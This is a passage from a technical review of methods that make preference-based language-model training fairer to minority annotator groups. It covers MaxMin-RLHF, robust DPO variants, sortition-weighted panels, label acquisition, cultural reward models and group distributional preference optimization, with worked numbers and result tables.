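Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep the separate reward model but train one for each group. They begin with a proof that a single reward model must fail somebody. For a group $u$, they compare a model tuned for that group alone with a model tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, and score both by the group's own reward. The pooled model falls short by at least

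$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, and $\epsilon$ measures how much more distinct its preferences are than those of the other groups. The constants $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ describe the policy and the reward model's features.

In an 80–20 population, $1-\eta_u$ is 0.8 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority, so the guaranteed shortfall is four times as large for the minority. Shrinking the minority from 20% to 2% raises the factor only from 0.8 to 0.98, so once a group is small, the bound depends mainly on how unusual its preferences are. The outline of the proof squares the difference between reward models, which seems to give a smaller bound than the one stated, though it would still be larger for the minority. The proof shows that pooling causes a shortfall, but it doesn't show that another single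 model would do better for everyone, and none could on a comparison where the groups disagree.

MaxMin-RLHF doesn't require group labels, only the number of groups and a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each annotator to the group whose model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices taken together. Each reward model then trains on the comparisons from its group's current members, and the two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

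The algorithm also tunes the language model in rounds. In each round, it calculates the average reward of the current model's responses for every group, then updates the model to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty.

Picking the lowest-scoring group is difficult because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged but could move that group from worst off to best off. A developer would first have to put the reward models on a common scale, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

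Careless annotators are another difficulty. Someone who clicks at random fits no group and ends up in one by chance. But if enough people share a bad habit, such as always choosing the first response, they could form a group, and the algorithm would then optimize for that group's preferences.

### The simulated annotators

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preferences were for film reviews with a positive tone and 20% were for short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This worked because the two preferences are compatible, whereas no response can satisfy both sides of a contested comparison.

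In the larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, with prompts describing each group's preferences. They first trained a single reward model without quality weights, varying only the ratio of majority to minority users. The table shows its accuracy in predicting each group's choices. The last column is calculated from the others and weights each group's accuracy by the group's size.

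| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Both, by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Even without filtering or reweighting, accuracy for the minority falls from 70% to 42%, and most of the drop occurs by the time the majority is twice as large. At every ratio beyond 1:1, the reward model does worse for the minority than guessing. A developer who tested it on users in the same proportions as the training data would miss this at 10:1, because overall accuracy is slightly higher there than at 1:1.

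Chakraborty and colleagues then tuned Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared the tuned and original models' responses to 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows how often the tuned model won, with the majority's figure first.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
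| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 57.8% / 44.0% | 55.6% / 51.7% | 55.6% / 48.9% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 54.8% / 48.0% | 52.1% / 49.4% | 58.1% / 46.7% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over the 10:1 models is 10 to 15 points for the minority in all three pairs, and the majority loses nothing. But the algorithm appears to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. In that row, its advantage for the minority is 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about 7 points either way, so the benefit of the worst-group step is uncertain even though all six differences favour it.

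The clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real task because there were only two kinds of user, the algorithm looked for two groups, and GPT-4 followed one written preference for each kind of user. Real annotators hold mixtures of views, and many label only a few comparisons.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

KLDPO and its companion method, WDPO, do not use groups. WDPO penalizes the model if small changes to a comparison would change the loss a lot. Their developers trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly favoured texts expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that shifted gradually towards anger. Plain DPO did best when the test matched the training data but became much worse as the preferences shifted, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed fairly stable. The robust methods need more data, at least in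 theory. The proven bound on their error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, compared with the square root for DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The paper leaves open whether a better proof would close this gap.

A worst case over the entire dataset can also put weight on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, call this overly conservative. Their method, DPO-PRO, leaves the prompts and responses alone and considers only how wrong the labels might be. It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer A, and moves this estimate against the model's current belief by

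$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

where $\rho$ sets the amount of caution. With $q=0.8$ and $\rho=0.1$, the target for A drops to 67%, so the minority's share rises to 33%, the same as under KLDPO at $\tau=1$. When $q$ is close to 1, almost nothing changes. A comparison with near-universal agreement therefore keeps its strong signal, which makes a few slips much less harmful than under Hashimoto and colleagues' method. If a fifth of the labels are slips, though, DPO-PRO raises them as much as it would raise a fifth who disagree.

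Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO withstands noisy labels better than plain DPO and earlier DRO-based methods. One of their tests concerned a maternal health programme whose staff can phone only some of the mothers each week. A language model turns instructions such as "prioritize older individuals" into a formula for choosing whom to call. A language model also judged which formula was better, so the noise in this test did not come from people with different values.

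*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) is designed to handle three kinds of change at once. It puts more weight on groups with high losses, makes small adverse changes to each prompt's numerical representation, and assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of labels might be reversed. The assumption about reversed labels adds a penalty of $\rho$ times the score gap whenever the gap is positive. For the 80–20 comparison, this gives a minority share of $1-0.8(1-\rho)$, or 24% at $\rho=0.05$. Like label smoothing, the penalty moves every split towards 50–50, whether the minority labels reflect dissent or error.

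Jian and Yang tested each part separately on simulated preferences about emotional texts, with a different mix of groups in training and testing. The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 76.2% |
| TPO, group weights only | 76.8% |
| TPO, label penalty only | 78.0% |
| TPO, altered prompts only | 80.4% |
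| TPO, all three parts | 81.7% |

The group weights had almost no effect, even though the worst-off group was more than 5 points below the average under plain DPO. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the weights slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, from 83.44% to 83.39%. The weights may have had little effect partly because the groups were six clusters that an algorithm had formed from the content of the prompts and responses, not groups of people. The clusters therefore resemble topics, and a model may do badly on a topic for reasons that extra weight cannot fix.

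Jian and Yang also flipped training labels to test how label errors affect TPO. With random flips, the noise correction from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did best, as expected, since it assumes such errors, and TPO generally did better than plain DPO. When an attacker flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest score gaps, TPO did best at higher flip rates. So a worst-case method need not fail when labels are wrong. Jian and Yang credit the penalty on large gaps, which limits how confident the model can become, and their result does not show that extra weight on high-loss groups is safe.

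### The price of protecting the worst-off

Training for the worst-off group can make the average worse. In the 80–20 comparison with hidden groups, it necessarily raises the average loss per label, from 0.50 to 0.69. The test results are more mixed. TPO's group weights lowered average accuracy on data like the training data from 86.9% to 84.9% with the Qwen model and raised it slightly with the Llama model. Ramesh and colleagues accept that the objective can be too conservative, and offer a blend of the average loss, with weight $1-\chi$, and the worst group's loss, with weight $\chi$. If the average counts every label equally, the minority's share of the weight in the 80–20 comparison is $0.2+0.8\chi$ until it reaches half at $\chi=0.375$. They leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

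The disagreement about where to set $\chi$ is much older than language models. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their method to the political philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair society does as well as possible for its worst-off members. They note that the method inherits the standard criticisms of Rawls, including extreme risk aversion. Economists have pointed out that if each extra benefit matters less to people who already have plenty, maximising total welfare will favour the badly off without ignoring everyone else. That argument supports a moderate $\chi$ over a pure worst-group objective.

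The need for group labels is a practical obstacle, and each workaround has a drawback. DRO over single comparisons needs no labels but amplifies mistakes in the data. MaxMin-RLHF's clustering needs annotator identifiers, which many public datasets lack, and enough comparisons per person to tell the groups apart. Clustering by text finds topics rather than groups of people. Country or gender is easier to record, but as the toxicity ratings from Germany and the United States showed, people within such groups disagree a great deal. A worst-group objective therefore protects the group's usual view and can fail to help members who disagree with it.

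Ramesh and colleagues also concede that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. This is hardly a defect, because ordinary training already fits an even split when two hidden groups of equal size hold opposite views. A developer can easily check whether the method is worth using by comparing each group's loss after ordinary training.

The most serious objection is that a worst-group objective ignores how small a group is. If the model has no information about group membership and 1% of annotators reject an answer that everyone else prefers, the objective will pull the fitted preferences to 50–50, as it would if 20% rejected the answer. Each label from the 1% then counts 99 times as much as anyone else's. These annotators might be people whom the usual answer harms or a few trolls, and the objective treats both the same way.

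A group can also hold up training when its preferences aren't unusual, simply because its members disagree with one another. Suppose the model can see the groups, and members of one group split 60–40 on every comparison. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 0.67 for them. Members of a second group split 95–5, so a perfect model's loss for them would be 0.20. Once the second group's loss is below 0.67, reducing it further doesn't improve the worst-group objective. The model reaches that point when it gives the second group's preferred answer a probability of only about 51%. Training can therefore stop before the model has learned much of the second group's near-consensus, because the first group's loss can't fall any further. Subtracting a perfect model's loss for each group from the actual loss would fix this, and repeated labels could help to estimate the perfect model's loss.

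Developers can limit the influence of a tiny group. Hashimoto and colleagues' method requires a minimum group size, although this doesn't always exclude mistakes. TPO limits how far each group's weight can move from its share of the data. With a limit of 10 percentage points, a hidden minority of 20% can reach a fitted share of 30%, and one of 1% can reach 11%. That is 11 times the smaller group's original share, but no longer enough to cancel everyone else's preferences.

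## Weighting people by representation instead of weighting comparisons by quality

When a model has no information about who is asking, a worst-group objective pushes a minority's share of the fitted preferences towards half, whatever the minority's size, and a loss-based weight can push that share towards zero. A developer can instead set each group's share in advance to match its share of a stated population. The weights then depend on who the annotators are, and a label keeps its weight even if the model fits it badly.

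### Making a few annotators stand for many

Suppose a fifth of a population is over 65, but only 50 of a developer's 1,000 annotators are. Dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the annotators gives a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 for each older annotator and 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 for each younger one. If the older annotators all prefer response B and everyone else prefers A, the weights raise B's share of the fitted preferences from 5% to 20%. But if the model starts out equally likely to give either response, tuning it at $\beta=0.1$ still makes A about a million times as likely as B, so the weights correct the reward model more than they correct the replies.

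Unequal weights also make the result less precise. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size for these 1,000 annotators is about 679, so weighting reduces precision as much as losing about a third of them would. If only five of the 1,000 were over 65, each would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would fall to 116. A careless annotator among those five would then have 4% of the total weight, compared with 0.1% if everyone were weighted equally.

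Capping the weights limits this damage but undoes much of the correction. With a cap of 10, the effective sample size rises from 116 to 632, but the five older annotators' share of the weight falls from 20% to 5.9%. Recruiting more older people is the only way to get both precision and representation.

Unlike worst-case weights on single comparisons, representation weights do not give mistakes extra influence if every group makes them at the same rate. But a small group may by chance include one or two careless people, who can distort the result.

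Weighting people by representation also doesn't restore the preferences that a quality filter has already removed. Suppose 40 of the 50 older annotators prefer B, and an agreement filter drops 30 of those 40. The developer then weights the remaining 20 older annotators up to a fifth of the total. Half of those 20 prefer A, although most of the original 50 preferred B. The age balance is now correct, but B's share is 10%, when it would have been 16% without the filter.

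### Panels chosen by lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrows sortition, the practice of choosing a citizens' assembly by lottery. It sets quotas so that a panel of annotators roughly matches American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Many lotteries can satisfy the quotas, so the algorithm picks the one that maximizes the lowest individual chance of selection, then the next lowest, and so on.

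They train models in two ways. The hard panel uses only the comparisons from one group of people drawn by the lottery. The soft panel keeps everybody and weights each person by their chance of selection. In the example above, a panel of 100 people with 20 over 65 would give each older annotator a 40% chance and each younger one 8.4%. The ratio between these chances is 4.75, the same as between the weights of 4 and 0.84.

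The two objectives agree on average. Let $L_i$ be the average loss on person $i$'s comparisons, $\pi_i$ that person's chance of selection and $k$ the size of the panel $S$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac1k\sum_{i\in S}L_i\right]=\frac1k\sum_i \pi_i L_i,$$

because person $i$ appears in the sum with probability $\pi_i$. The left side is the hard panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, and the right side is the soft panel's loss.

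Sana and colleagues tested both on PRISM, which records annotators' demographics. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 annotators. The team tuned Llama models with DPO and tested them against a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 Americans had written for an earlier project by proposing and voting on rules. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers. For each 8-billion-parameter model, the table shows how many of the other four it outranked on average.

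| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No tuning | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the hard panel beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time and the soft panel beat it 52.0%. The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but the gaps were smaller.

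Representation alone probably doesn't explain the hard panel's lead. Its loss is a noisier version of the soft panel's, so a typical hard panel should do no better. All the models trained for the same number of steps, however, so the hard panel's model trained on each comparison about 20 times and the soft panel's on each one twice. The two smallest datasets also produced the best models. Sana and colleagues retrained those two models for fewer steps, so that their parameters moved no further than the others', and the ranking did not change. But the hard panel's model still trained on each comparison about 12 times. A model trained in the same way on a random panel of 145 people would show how much the quotas contributed, but the five models in the comparison do not include one. All five also come from a single draw of the lottery.

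Some of the soft panel's smaller gain, two points over an even contest, may also come from reducing the influence of prolific annotators, which requires no demographic data. Both panels average each person's comparisons before combining people, so somebody with 100 comparisons counts no more than somebody with ten, whereas the unweighted model counts every comparison equally.

A later version of the work, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (ICML 2026), adds a second dataset and finds that the better scheme depends on the data. The hard panel still does best on PRISM, but the soft panel is more competitive when the hard panel would discard much higher-quality data. That fits the example of the pool with 50 older annotators, where a hard panel with the right age balance can have at most 250 people, while weighting everyone gives an effective sample size of 679.

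The constitution is a good test of whether a model follows principles that an American public collectively endorsed. It provides little evidence of how well the model represents Americans who voted against those principles, so a model could score well without reflecting their views.

### Buying labels for people whom models predict badly

Reweighting can only change how much a developer's existing labels count. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers the earlier decision of whose labels to pay for. In its setup, a language model predicts each person's preferences from a description of them, and the developer can afford to replace a fifth of the predictions with real answers.

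Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), gives each person a score $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for how accurately the data represents them. It then repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain in welfare, which is roughly

$$\frac{s}{M}\times w_i\times (U_i+0.5)^{\rho-1},\qquad s=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Here $p$ is the first model's probability that the person prefers one response, $q$ is the average probability from three stronger models, and $M$ is the number of comparisons per person. The developer sets $w_i$ higher for people whose preferences matter most to the application, and lowers $\rho$ to favour people whom the data represents badly. At $\rho=1$, an improvement counts the same whatever the person's score. At $\rho=-5$, an improvement for someone with a score of 0.7 counts 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone with a score of 0.9.

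Ding and colleagues tested the method on synthetic personas and on OpinionQA, a collection of real Americans' survey answers. The table gives accuracy scores, as percentages, for 895 Midwestern respondents. The designated group is a random tenth of them, and "with priorities" means that this group gets double weight and $\rho=-5$.

| Answers bought | Average | Worst-served tenth | Designated tenth |
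|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 23.9 | 43.7 |
| A random fifth | 54.3 | 35.8 | 54.2 |
| WAPA, everyone equal | 58.4 | 39.8 | 58.2 |
| WAPA, with priorities | 57.9 | 40.6 | 68.3 |
| Best possible fifth, with the same priorities | 62.7 | 59.8 | 74.7 |

Much of the improvement is automatic, since a real answer has no error by definition. Replacing a random fifth of the guesses with real answers should raise the average from 42.7 to about 54.2, and the actual result was almost exactly that. WAPA adds about four more points. Its priorities clearly benefit the designated group but do much less for those who are worst served.

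The last row shows how much better the worst-served could have done if the developer had known which guesses were wrong. WAPA has to estimate which ones are wrong from disagreement and uncertainty among models. Suppose every model uses someone's age, religion and occupation to predict with 95% confidence that they prefer A, but they actually prefer B. Then $s$ is only 0.05, compared with 0.41 when the first model assigns a probability of 90% and the stronger ones assign 50%. WAPA is therefore unlikely to collect people's answers about the views that set them apart from others like them.

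The priorities also had little effect on trained models. Ding and colleagues tuned models with DPO on the synthetic personas, putting each persona's description in the prompt. For the African personas, the worst-served tenth scored 78.4 on new comparisons with guesses alone, 79.6 with a random fifth of true labels, 81.2 with WAPA and 81.8 with all the true labels. Choosing informative comparisons therefore helped, but when they varied the priorities in two of the collections, no score for personas in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points.

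Helping a fixed group of badly served people does not guarantee that the worst-off do better. In another test, Ding and colleagues gave priority to the tenth of people whom the models seemed to predict worst at the start. That group gained more than three points, but the score of the people who ended up in the bottom tenth fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points because less of the budget was left for others.

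### Keeping what a global reward model gets wrong

A loss filter discards labels that a model contradicts. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. It runs a global reward model, trained on broad preference data, on comparisons from one country. It then drops the comparisons the global model already gets right and trains a reward model for that country on the rest.

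Such a filter can leave mostly mistakes in the data. Suppose the global model gives response A a probability of 90%, and 95 of 100 Chilean annotators choose A while the other five choose B by accident. The filter drops the 95 labels for A and keeps the five accidental ones, so all the remaining labels favour B.

To limit this, Oh and colleagues shrink a label's weight as the disagreement grows. If $p$ is the global model's probability for the recorded label, the standard weight is

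$$W=\min\left(\frac{p}{1-p},\,1\right).$$

A label gets a weight of 0.67 if the global model gives it a probability of 40%, 0.11 at 10%, and 0.01 at 1%. The five slips together count for about half a label. If 60 Chileans had chosen B on reflection, their labels would together count for almost seven, so a preference that many people share can still have an effect. But if only one person had chosen B on reflection, that label would get the same small weight as a single slip.

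For very unlikely labels, this weight is nearly the same as Dr. DPO's at its default setting, so strong dissent loses influence here too. But the global model stays fixed, so a label's weight does not keep falling as training moves away from it.

The method's results for seven countries in PRISM depend heavily on the weights. The table shows how often a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project predicted annotators' choices, averaged over the countries.

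| Training | All comparisons | Comparisons the global model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (the global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All labels, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

With the filter alone, the model's predictions were the opposite of the global model's on nearly two thirds of comparisons, and its overall accuracy was below chance. Adding the weights fixed this, and the untuned combination was 13 points more accurate on the distinctive choices than ordinary training, with no loss of overall accuracy. The tuned settings keep more of the comparisons that the global model got right by only a small margin. They raise overall accuracy slightly but lose nearly all of the gain on distinctive choices.

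Oh and colleagues caution that a very high figure in the last column may mean the model is skewed, since some of those labels are mistakes. That is reasonable, but nobody knows what share are mistakes, so the right figure is also unknown. They also ran a control that many studies of filters omit, in which they kept a random subset of the same size and used the same weights. This gave 60.3% overall, compared with 63.7% for their filter in the same test. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, the combination did slightly worse than ordinary training, so the benefit may not carry over to stronger models.

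What counts as distinctive also depends on the global model. Oh and colleagues leave out the United States and the United Kingdom because they treat those countries' opinions as the majority's. A Chilean who disagrees with most other Chileans but agrees with the global model loses the "distinctive" label at the first step. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one group can hide its internal minorities.

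### The target decides which labels are useful

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that learns how to weight a large dataset so that a model trained on it does well on a small target dataset supplied by the developer. The algorithm starts with equal weights and trains the model for a while. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on the target, adjusts the weights, and repeats. It uses neither demographic groups nor a fixed rule for suspicious labels.

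The large dataset had about 155,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. One target consisted of science, mathematics and coding comparisons, labelled by qualified annotators or by checks of mathematical correctness. Without weights, the reward model's loss on held-out comparisons of this kind was 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 it would get by guessing at random. The learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. When Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the weights on those examples fell during learning.

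They present the method as a way to reduce subjective decisions about what makes data good. It does remove the need to write rules for individual examples. The largest subjective decision remains, because somebody still has to choose the target. Suppose 80% of the large dataset's labels favour A and 20% favour B, and the algorithm can weight the two kinds of label freely. To match a target in which a share $t$ prefers B, each label for B needs

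$$\frac{4t}{1-t}$$

times the weight of a label for A. That is 0 if nobody in the target prefers B, 1 if 20% do, 4 if half do, and 16 if 80% do. The labels and the people who gave them are the same in every case.

This is harmless for mathematics, since a target of correct solutions favours annotators who recognise correct solutions. On matters of taste, a sincere group whose preferences are missing from the target would lose weight just as the bots did. The effect can also spread beyond the original dataset. Driss and colleagues trained a simple rule to predict a comparison's weight from its text, and it still helped on comparisons that weren't used to train it. A few thousand target labels could thus determine how much influence later annotators have.

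A developer could also use this property to improve representation, by asking a representative panel for a few thousand comparisons and weighting a much larger dataset towards them. Small groups would still be a problem, because a group that makes up 1% of the panel would supply only about 30 of 3,000 target comparisons. Driss and colleagues found that, with a target of that size, longer optimization on the largest dataset kept improving the fit to the target while results on held-out comparisons got worse.

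### How much a category says about a value

Demographic weighting changes the result little when the groups mostly agree. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 annotators are over 65. If 60% of them and 40% of the younger annotators prefer B, B's unweighted share is 41%. Raising the older annotators' share of the total weight from 5% to 20% lifts B to 44% but reduces the effective sample by a third. The earlier toxicity ratings suggest that such weak differences between groups are common.

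Sana and colleagues concede that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Only 56 of their panel's 145 members took part from the United States, so a religious, married 40-year-old in Britain can fill an American quota without sharing typical American views on guns or health care. The quotas also apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right number of young people and of religious people but hardly anyone who is both. People who answered "other" or declined to answer have no quota.

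*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* infers which population shares of each opinion could have produced the comparisons, then gives each opinion influence in proportion to its share. Because this method doesn't use categories, it could capture a minority that cuts across age and ethnicity. But it estimates shares among the people who supplied the comparisons, so it cannot correct for people the developer never recruited.

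No weighting of people can recover a preference that neither response in a comparison expresses. In a study of 15,000 people in five countries, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that human preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 language models. It concludes that the usual ways of collecting comparisons cannot capture this variety, because the responses people choose between are too similar.

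### Which population to represent

A developer who weights people by representation must choose which population to represent, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose 20% of a country's adults prefer response B to response A, but 60% of the product's users do. Weighting to match all adults gives fitted odds of 4 to 1 for A. If the weights match users instead, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for B, and tuning at $\beta=0.1$ a model that starts with even odds between the two responses produces odds of about 58 to 1 for B.

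It is defensible to match raters to either the product's users or all adults. Users are the people the answers affect, but they are also the people earlier versions of the product suited, so matching them can make an early bias permanent. Matching all adults includes people who might use the product if it served them better. For a tool that removes abusive posts, neither population may be the right one to match. The hypothetical toxicity project described earlier deliberately recruited people who had experienced harassment, in numbers far above their share of any population.

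Critics can challenge a published reference population just as they can a published exclusion rule. If the developer also releases the labels with each annotator's group attached, critics can recalculate the weights for a different population and see which answers change. This requires demographic data, which some annotators have good reason not to give.

A single reference population can also be too broad. For a question in Malayalam, the preferences of Malayalam readers matter most, but weighting people to match American adults would give those readers almost no influence.

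## Models that represent more than one set of preferences

Quality weights, worst-group weights and representation weights all change how much each label counts, but the model still learns only one score per response. When annotators disagree about two responses, one scores higher unless they tie, and a model tuned at a low $\beta$ gives that response nearly every time, even if its lead is modest. To serve both sides, a developer also has to change what the model learns from the labels.

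### Why one score has to pick a winner

Halpern and colleagues find that a reward model ranks the responses to a prompt by a voting rule called the Borda rule, if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. With only two responses, the majority's choice always wins, and weights can only change which side counts as the majority.

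With more than two responses, the highest-scoring one may be a compromise. Suppose 55 annotators rank A first, C second and B third, while 45 rank C first, B second and A third. C gets the highest score even though most annotators prefer A to C, because C beats a random alternative 72.5% of the time and A does so 55% of the time. A single score can therefore protect a minority from the majority's first choice if the responses include a compromise.

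Choosing replies by lottery gives minority preferences only limited help. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over responses that no other set beats by majority preference, and Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards it. The lottery mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. If one response beats every other, it gets all the probability, even if each majority is only 51%. In the earlier example, the lottery would always pick A.

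### Three ways to be pluralistic

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic alignment, which differ in how the model handles disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work published up to October 14, 2026, illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

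An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The 20% who want no change would see their view in every reply, and so would a group of 10%, if that still counted as a significant part of the population.

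A model that represents several sets of preferences can leave out views that people hold or include views that nobody holds. If people hold five views and a model lists four, of which three are real, it covers 60% of the views and 75% of its list is valid. It can also create a false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help, although Sorensen and colleagues note that language models struggle to do this. *POW* (2025) found evidence of omission, as most of the models it tested seemed unable to express authoritarian-left or liberal-right positions. Cautious centrist replies don't solve this problem. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral.

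A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user or developer specifies, such as a religion, a political school or a concern for people with limited mobility. A minority of any size can get a complete answer from its own perspective, but its members have to ask for it, and everyone else still gets the default. The model fails if it ignores the request or responds with a caricature. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy, and a model expresses support 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The instruction moves the model in the right direction but increases its error from 10 percentage points to 35. A model can also answer correctly without following the specified perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that in one domain, models reached similar accuracy despite differing greatly in how well they followed an organization's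 decision policy.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. In the 80–20 comparison, the minority's response would appear in 20% of replies instead of one in a million. This is useful to a researcher piloting a survey with a model. It is less useful for advice, because the model has no information about who is asking. Members of the minority get their preferred answer 20% of the time and members of the majority get theirs 80% of the time, so 68% of users are satisfied ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). Always giving the majority's answer would satisfy 80% of users, but nobody in the minority.

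A model can also match the overall frequencies while getting every group's wrong. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one with 80% support for an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50%. A small average error can also hide the loss of a minority view. If people split 70–20–10 across three options and the model splits 70–30–0, only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model gives no weight to the option that one person in ten prefers.

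### Group Distributional Preference Optimization

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, first examined how ordinary DPO affects minority opinions. Using survey questions on which people in one country disagreed, they separated test comparisons in which the preferred response expressed the most common opinion from those in which it expressed the least common one. During training, the reward margin (the DPO score gap in favour of the preferred response) rose for the majority comparisons but stayed negative and kept falling for the minority ones. This happened in both GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, without any quality weights.

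The researchers attribute this finding to opposing labels cancelling each other out. Labels cancel completely only when the split is even, and otherwise the more common label outweighs the other. The finding also depends on how the researchers built the pairs. They chose the preferred opinion in proportion to its popularity and the rejected one at random. With five opinions, one that 8% of people hold is therefore preferred in 8% of pairs and rejected in about 23%. DPO should learn a negative margin from such data, so the finding shows DPO working as designed, with bad results for the minority.

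Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), separates how common an opinion is from how well a response expresses it. Yao and colleagues call the opinion a belief, $b$, and write the probability of a response as

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_b p(b\mid x)\,p(y\mid b,x).$$

The method has four steps.

1. Count how many people hold each belief about a question, or set the shares by hand.
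2. Train the model to begin its reply with a marker for a belief, and to give each marker the probability that matches its share.
3. Add the belief to the prompt and apply DPO. After "very bad job", for example, the model learns to prefer a response that criticizes the policy over one that praises it.
4. When a user asks a question, let the model draw a belief and then write a response that supports it.

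The third step removes the conflict, as mentioning a screen reader did in the earlier example, because people who disagree about the policy can still agree on which response expresses a given opinion of it.

Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on questions from GlobalOpinionQA and trained a separate model for each of three countries. The survey shares were real, but GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. The table shows the average distance between Pythia-2.8B's beliefs and each country's, where 0 is a perfect match. Imitation means training a model to copy the preferred responses.

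| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

DPO started from the imitation model and made its match to the distribution much worse. A developer who cares about the distribution could therefore get more than three quarters of GDPO's advantage over DPO by stopping after imitation, which is much cheaper.

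The distances measure only the marker at the start of the reply. GPT-4o classified the text after the marker as expressing the same belief in only 57–59% of GDPO's replies, compared with 44–47% after imitation. A model can therefore produce the marker for the minority's opinion at the right rate and then produce text that supports something else. In a second test, the beliefs were star ratings and the responses were real Amazon reviews of 692 films. GDPO again had the closest match and the most consistent text. Most preference datasets don't label the belief behind each choice, so a developer would have to infer it. Yao and colleagues suggest using software that detects the stance of a text.

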